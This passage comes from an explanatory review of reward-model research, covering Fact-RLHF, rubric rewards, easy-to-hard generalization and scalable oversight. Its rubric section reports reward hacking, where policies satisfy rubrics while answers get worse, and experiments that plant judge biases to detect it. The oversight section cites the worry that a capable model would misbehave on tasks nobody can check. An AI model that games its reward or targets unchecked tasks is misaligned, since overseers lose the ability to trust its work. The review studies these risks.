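"Minimal supervision" in SALMON therefore means that nobody had to compare this model's answers. This saves money, since fresh comparisons are the part of RLHF that developers must keep paying for. The claim is still weaker than saying that a few dozen rules are enough to learn what people prefer.

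### LLaVA-RLHF: giving the reward model the facts

Sun and colleagues suspect that Dromedary-2's false claims stem from the limits of its reward model, and they suggest adding outside tools to check facts. They had already tried something similar with images. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) worked with LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about pictures. A version of GPT-4 that could not see images had written LLaVA's training conversations from captions and object positions, so some of them described things that weren't there. When shown a motorcycle with no rider and asked the rider's gender, LLaVA answered that it was a woman.

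The team first fine-tuned LLaVA on a better mixture of data, including about 122,000 examples from existing human-annotated datasets, and called the result LLaVA-SFT+. They then paid crowdworkers $3,000 for 10,000 new comparisons. The workers had to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations (claims that the image does not support) and consider helpfulness only to break ties.

A reward model trained on these comparisons often missed hallucinations because it started from the same flawed vision model as the policy. The team's remedy, Fact-RLHF, gives the reward model extra text. For most photographs, this is five human-written captions from an earlier dataset. For questions from another dataset, it is three human-written explanations of the correct answer. The reward model receives this text both in training and when it scores new answers. The policy model receives only the image and the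 question, so it can't copy the captions.

If an answer mentions an umbrella and none of the five captions does, the reward model can use that as evidence against the answer. The captions are less useful for small details. For example, "A fire hydrant on a street" can't be used to check whether an assistant got the colour of the hydrant's cap wrong. Fact-RLHF also penalizes longer answers and wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The team had rewarded length on general questions in SALMON, but here they found that longer answers led to more hallucinations.

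Sun and his colleagues wrote MMHal-Bench to measure hallucination. It has 96 questions about images, chosen because the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA got them wrong. GPT-4 grades each answer against a human-written one. In a check on two models, its judgments of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched people's 94 percent of the time. The second test, LLaVA-Bench, measures general quality as a percentage of the score that GPT-4 gives to its own text-only answers.

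| Model | MMHal-Bench score (higher is better) | Share of answers with hallucinations | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 1.55 | 0.76 | 81.0 |
| LLaVA-SFT+, 7 billion | 1.76 | 0.67 | 86.3 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7 billion | 2.05 | 0.68 | 94.1 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion | 1.11 | 0.84 | 84.9 |
| LLaVA-SFT+, 13 billion | 2.43 | 0.55 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 13 billion | 2.53 | 0.57 | 95.6 |

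Reinforcement learning with Fact-RLHF raised the overall scores, but the share of answers with hallucinations also rose slightly at both model sizes, by one or two answers out of 96. The large drop in hallucinations had come earlier, from fine-tuning on better data. These figures don't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that Fact-RLHF "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs". The abstract also claims a 60 percent improvement over other baselines on MMHal-Bench, but the best rival in the full results, InstructBLIP, scored 2.14, and LLaVA-RLHF's 2.53 is only 18 percent higher.

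One of the paper's showcase answers has the same problem. Asked where a photograph was taken, LLaVA-RLHF answered that it was taken at George Bush Intercontinental Airport and that a large sign gave the airport's name. But the slogan quoted in the reference answer welcomes visitors to Houston, which has two major airports.

Better evidence that the extra facts help comes from a comparison with ordinary RLHF. With policy and reward models of the same sizes, ordinary RLHF scored 93.4 on LLaVA-Bench and 1.8 on MMHal-Bench, while Fact-RLHF scored 94.1 and 2.1. On MMHal-Bench, ordinary RLHF did no better than fine-tuning alone. The team says the ordinary version had learned to get higher rewards by giving longer answers. Since Fact-RLHF combines captions with the penalty for wrong answers, we can't tell from this comparison how much the captions contributed.

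Fact-RLHF addresses the weakness acknowledged in the SALMON paper, but only when someone has already written down the facts, as with image captions. Nobody has written them down for tasks that people can't do themselves, and Sun's next project trained reward models on easier problems instead.

### Later reward models guided by principles and rubrics

Several groups have since built reward models that take written criteria. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes one that writes out its reasoning before it scores and ranks a set of answers under a given principle. Like SALMON's reward model, it is trained on preferences paired with principles, to teach it to follow principles that were not in the training data.

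The choice of principles matters. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) compared principles that models wrote for themselves with a filtered set, which kept only principles that led to correct scores. On Chat Hard, a test of picking the better of two answers, the filtered set raised one model's score from 64.0 to 68.0 and another's from 75.9 to 77.8. Self-written principles barely helped. The filter relied on known correct answers, so it can't be used to select good principles for tasks where nobody knows the correct answer.

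Sun and colleagues had noticed that the best principle depends on the task, while SALMON mostly drew its principles at random. Newer work often uses a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward:

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

Each criterion c_k has a weight w_k, and s is the score that a judge gives answer y on that criterion. Suppose a rubric for the question about bread gives 3 points for suggesting a yeast test and 1 for asking about the oven. An answer that does only the first earns 3. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that such checklists clearly beat a judge who gives one overall rating. But adding up points loses information, because answers that pass different criteria can get the same total. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani,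 Souri and colleagues (2026) instead estimate quality from which criteria an answer passes and fails, much as an exam board can weight questions by how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. With a small Qwen model, their method scored 1.7 points higher across four test sets than GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

Rubrics have not ended reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes. The judge may credit criteria that an answer fails, or the rubric may leave out something important. A stronger judge helps with the first but can't fix the second. In one test, strong judge models rated the trained model above the original when they graded by the rubric, but below it when they judged overall quality without the rubric. A policy model can satisfy the rubric while its answers get worse in qualities the rubric doesn't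 cover, such as factual precision and conciseness.

One proposed remedy, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs faulty rubrics before reinforcement learning begins. Another, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), randomly removes some criteria at each training step, so the policy model's target keeps changing, much as it did with SALMON's three random principles.

Researchers have also begun to look for hacks that nobody has described in advance, since SALMON's repair could not handle these. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a policy model starts to exploit them. They then test whether an AI agent can spot that moment from the training logs. The experiments in *Rubric Dropout* use a second, stronger judge from a different model family and treat a widening gap between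 the two judges' scores as a warning sign. This method works without a description of the hack, but it requires a better judge than the one used in training. It also misses hacks that fool both judges, because their scores rise together.

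## Easy-to-hard generalization: supervising easy problems to solve harder ones (2024–2026)

Fact-RLHF could check an answer only against facts that people had already written down. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper that Sun led jointly with Longhui Yu of Peking University, studies how a model can learn to solve hard problems for which people supply no answers, given human labels only for easy ones.

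The simplest approach is to fine-tune a model on solutions to easy problems and hope it can solve harder ones. Sun and Yu's team expected an evaluator (a reward model) to generalize to hard problems better than a generator (the model that writes the solutions), because judging a solution is often easier than producing one. They therefore trained an evaluator on easy problems and used it to score a generator's attempts at hard ones.

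Leike roughly estimates this gap in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post about OpenAI's alignment plans. In the InstructGPT experiments, workers were better at judging answers than at writing them, by about as much as a model improves with 100 to 1,000 times more training compute. This estimate comes from everyday assistant tasks, and the gap may be smaller on other tasks.

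### The easy and hard problems, and three kinds of evaluator

MATH is a set of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels. Sun and Yu's team treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and gave the models the questions, solutions and answers for those levels, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The generators and evaluators were versions of Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, with 7 or 34 billion parameters.

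An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from one label per solution, which records whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label for each step. The team also trained a combined model on both kinds of label. In a balanced test where guessing scores 50 percent, the 7-billion-parameter PRM correctly judged 80 percent of individual steps and 64 percent of whole solutions. The ORM scored 64 percent on steps and 72 percent on solutions, and the combined model scored 80 percent on steps and 74 percent on solutions.

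The evaluator's main use is weighted voting. Suppose a shop takes 20 percent off a £100 coat and then another 10 percent off the reduced price. The generator writes five solutions. Three add the discounts together and answer £70, and two apply them in turn and answer £72, which is correct. A plain majority vote picks £70. A PRM instead gives each line a probability of being correct, and the product of these is the solution's score:

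| Solution | Scores of its three lines | Product | Number of solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the discounts, £70 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Applies them in turn, £72 | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.77 | 2 | 1.54 |

Each answer's total is the sum of the scores of the solutions that reach it, so £72 wins. The paper gives a real example, a level 5 problem about a robot crossing a hallway. The wrong answer, 36 metres, got 139 votes because many solutions mixed up hours and seconds, while the correct answer, 10 metres, got 99. The evaluator gave lower scores to the bad equations, and the totals were 11.3 for the wrong answer and 23.7 for the right one.

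### How much the evaluator helped

With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5 percent of the 500-problem test set MATH500, the best result in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at each difficulty level. The last column gives the results when the evaluator picks the single solution it scores highest.

| Generator and evaluator | Problems | One random solution | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Evaluator's top pick |
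|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | Easy | 37.5 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 67.4 |
| 34 billion | Hard | 10.2 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| 34 billion | All | 23.2 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 46.3 |
| 7 billion | Easy | 27.8 | 56.8 | 63.2 | 55.1 |
| 7 billion | Hard | 6.8 | 19.2 | 24.1 | 19.9 |
| 7 billion | All | 16.9 | 37.1 | 42.7 | 36.7 |

Most of the increase from 23.2 to 52.5 percent comes from voting, which needs no evaluator. The evaluator adds the last six points. Sun and Yu's team say that its advantage is greater on harder problems. This is true in relative terms, since with the evaluator the larger model solved 23 percent more hard problems than with a plain vote and only 9 percent more easy ones. In percentage points, the larger model's gains are nearly equal (6.2 hard, 5.9 easy), and the smaller model gained less on hard problems (4.9 against 6.4). By either measure, the evaluator helped on hard problems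 without ever having seen a labelled one, which is the paper's best evidence for its thesis.

The top-pick column is less encouraging, because choosing the solution the evaluator scored highest did no better than ignoring the evaluator and taking the most common answer. Sun and Yu's team suspect over-optimisation, where a few of the 1,024 solutions are wrong in ways that happen to score very well. Weighted voting reduces the influence of these solutions, but it only works when many solutions can end in the same short answer, which rules out proofs and essays.

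The 34-billion-parameter generator produced at least one solution with the right answer, out of 1,024, for 90 percent of level 4 problems and 83 percent of level 5 problems. Some of those right answers must be lucky guesses, but weighted voting found the right answer for only a third of the hard problems, so a better evaluator could find many more.

The team trained every evaluator in its re-ranking charts on easy data, so the charts don't show how much better an evaluator trained on all five levels would have done.

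Process reward models (PRMs) are trained on labels for each step, and outcome reward models (ORMs) on labels for the final answer. The two did about equally well at re-ranking, with PRMs slightly ahead on hard problems. A model combining them beat both when people had labelled the steps, but brought no clear benefit when the labels were automatic. The ORM's judgements agreed more with the PRM's than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, which suggests that it had learned to detect bad reasoning.

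The team repeated the test on APPS, a set of programming problems, with Code Llama as the generator and an ORM trained only on introductory problems. Without voting, the ORM had to choose one program out of 16. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the 34-billion-parameter model.

| Difficulty | Problems | One random program | Evaluator's choice | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
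| Introductory | 100 | 19.0 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| Interview | 300 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Competition | 100 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

The evaluator doubled the success rate on interview problems, which are harder than anything it was trained on, without any voting. On competition problems, it increased the number solved by only one.

### Three more hard problems

Re-ranking does not change the generator, but the team also used the evaluator's scores as a reward to train the 7-billion-parameter generator. In the main setting, the generator trains on all questions. The reward comes from known answers and the evaluator on easy questions, and from the evaluator alone on hard ones. The best model scored 34.0 percent on MATH500. Sun and Yu's team compare this with 33.0 percent, or five fewer problems, for the previous best model trained with reinforcement learning on all levels.

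The paper reports percentages that match only one split of the test set, into 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. The results below convert those percentages to counts for the models first fine-tuned on MetaMath, a set of solutions written by ChatGPT. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of better and worse solutions instead of on scores.

| Training | Questions | Reward on hard questions | Easy solved (of 238) | Hard solved (of 262) | Total |
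|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | Easy | – | 105 | 39 | 28.8% |
| PPO | Easy | – | 121 | 40 | 32.2% |
| PPO | All | Evaluator | 128 | 42 | 34.0% |
| PPO | All | Known answers | 121 | 35 | 31.2% |
| DPO | Easy | – | 128 | 42 | 34.0% |
| DPO | All | Evaluator | 118 | 28 | 29.2% |
| DPO | All | Known answers and evaluator | 114 | 32 | 29.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement from PPO with the evaluator came on easy problems, the difficulty levels that already had labels. It solved 23 more easy problems than fine-tuning alone, raising accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8%. It also solved three more of the 262 hard problems, raising accuracy from 14.9% to 16.0%, but that difference could well be chance.

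The model didn't need to train on the hard questions either, since DPO reached the same 34.0 percent with easy questions alone. When the team added the hard questions to DPO training, with the evaluator as judge, the number of hard problems solved fell from 39 to 28. The team added that run to the NeurIPS version after the first preprint. The PPO figures are the same in both versions.

Reward hacking can't fully explain the drop, because PPO also got worse on hard problems when it had the correct answers to them. Three of the four runs that included hard questions ended below the starting point of 39. A likelier cause is that a 7-billion-parameter model seldom solves these problems. In the team's other set of experiments, one random solution from such a model was right on about 3 percent of level 5 problems, so many of the "successes" it learned from may have been lucky guesses.

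Those other experiments used solutions from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset, and produced the best reinforcement learning result on hard problems. PPO with the evaluator raised the number of hard problems solved from 32 to 39 and the number of easy problems solved from 67 to 108. The starting model was weaker in these experiments, and the team notes that PPO greatly changed its writing style.

### What "human supervision on easy problems" meant

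For the 34.0 percent result, people contributed the problems and final answers, ChatGPT wrote the solutions, and the step labels came from Math-Shepherd, a dataset whose makers labelled each step automatically by letting a model continue from it and checking whether it reached the known answer. The abstract nevertheless credits the result to human supervision on easy problems alone. That description fits the 52.5 percent result better, since people labelled the steps in PRM800K, though an early version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The paper discloses this and calls the solutions "simulated human demonstrations".

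The team chose when to stop each reinforcement-learning run by accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, so known answers to hard problems helped select the final models. Truly unsolved problems have no such answers. The gain was three problems, so the choice of stopping point might matter as much as the method. Llemma had probably also been trained on plenty of mathematics beyond level 3 before the experiment.

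People can solve level 5 problems. Otherwise nobody could mark the test, but this limits how broadly the result applies. A level 5 problem mostly requires the same algebra and geometry as a level 3 problem, in more steps. The paper's example of the eventual target is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, and solving one may take ideas that appear in no easier problem.

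### Is easy training data enough without an evaluator?

The results from Sun and Yu's team give little support to their starting belief that generators trained on easy problems often fail on hard ones. Fine-tuned on only the easy MetaMath solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0 percent on the whole test, against 31.4 percent when fine-tuned on all levels. On the hard problems alone, the model fine-tuned on easy solutions scored slightly higher, at 14.9 percent against 13.7. The largest drop from leaving out hard solutions was 3.2 points, for the 34-billion-parameter model.

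Peter Hase and coauthors reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tests open models of up to 70 billion parameters on four question sets, ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and engineering. Models trained on easy data did surprisingly well on hard questions. Hase and coauthors add that easy data can be the better choice even when only hard questions matter, because hard data costs more and contains more mistakes. If a base model has already learned the material, a few easy examples may be enough to show it what kind of answer is wanted.

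Later evidence is less favourable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2026) ranks the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models performed on them, without using human judgments of difficulty. By that measure, neither training on easy data nor training on hard data gave consistent gains across the full range of difficulty. The two papers may disagree partly because they measure different things. A question that people find hard can be routine for a model trained on the relevant textbook, in which case success on it is weak evidence of generalization. MATH's difficulty levels are also human labels, so the same doubt applies to Sun and Yu's results, although their models' low scores at level 5 show that those problems were hard for Llemma too.

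Researchers have since trained process reward models (PRMs) with no human labels on either steps or answers, and found that they choose among solutions about as well as supervised PRMs. This suggests that much of an evaluator's skill comes from the base model, and that labels on easy problems mainly bring it out. PRMs also tend to become less reliable in the later steps of a solution, which is a drawback for this method because harder problems usually take more steps.

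### Weak labels, missing labels and help for the judge

Sun and Yu's team contrast their setting with weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor that labels every problem but makes mistakes. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and coauthors trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, using a method that encouraged GPT-4 to disagree with those labels when it was confident. The resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method did not work on the preference data used for ChatGPT, which is closer to the data needed for alignment.

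The two settings fail in different ways. A weak supervisor's labels on hard tasks may contain systematic errors, which a strong model could learn to copy. OpenAI warns that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate the errors of small models. In Sun and Yu's setting, the labels are reliable but stop at level 3, and nothing corrects the evaluator if it goes wrong above that level. Real supervision would probably have both problems, since people's judgement usually becomes less reliable before it fails altogether.

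Other scalable oversight methods try to keep people able to judge a model's work. For example, two AI systems can debate an answer in front of a human judge, or a person can split a task into parts small enough to check. Leike regards these methods and generalization as complementary, and would use generalization where evaluation is no easier than generation. But in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he calls relying on unchecked generalization a "leap of faith" and says he is "not a fan" of it. A superhuman model could probably tell which tasks nobody can check, and a model with bad intentions would choose those tasks to misbehave on. Sun and Yu's experiments don't test for this danger, since Llemma's errors were ordinary mathematical mistakes, not attempts to deceive its evaluator.

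In the post, Leike also asks how well a reward model trained by generalization holds up when another model optimises against it, a question OpenAI had not yet studied. Sun and Yu's results partly answer it for easy-to-hard evaluators. Their evaluators kept their advantage in weighted voting but lost it when used to pick a single winner from 1,024 candidates.

Helping the judge also has limits. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* that someone still has to understand the task well enough to divide it up or follow the debate. A judge who can't check the answer may reward the better debater. In their tests, with GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy was 74 percent when the stronger model defended the right answer and 57 percent when it defended a wrong one.

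### The Riemann hypothesis and research proposals

Kim and colleagues gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of work that people could not reliably supervise. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's model Claude.

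Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. That is far more than anyone could read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean's checker accepts a line only if it follows from earlier lines by fixed logical rules, so it rejects arguments that are persuasive but invalid. It isn't trained on easy proofs, so it doesn't have to generalize from them to hard ones. People still have to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

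For this problem, judging a solution was easier than producing one, as Sun and Yu's team had assumed, but the final check came from Lean's proof checker rather than a learned evaluator. A learned evaluator could still help guide the search for proofs. Its wrong scores would waste time, but the checker would reject any false proof that resulted.

Most work can't be checked mechanically the way Lean checks proofs. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs labelled by experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The Riemann proof came out the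 same month, which suggests that skill at producing checkable work does not automatically bring equal skill at judging work that can't be checked mechanically. An evaluator for research proposals would also have to learn from labels on which experts often disagree, whereas every easy problem in MATH came with a known answer.
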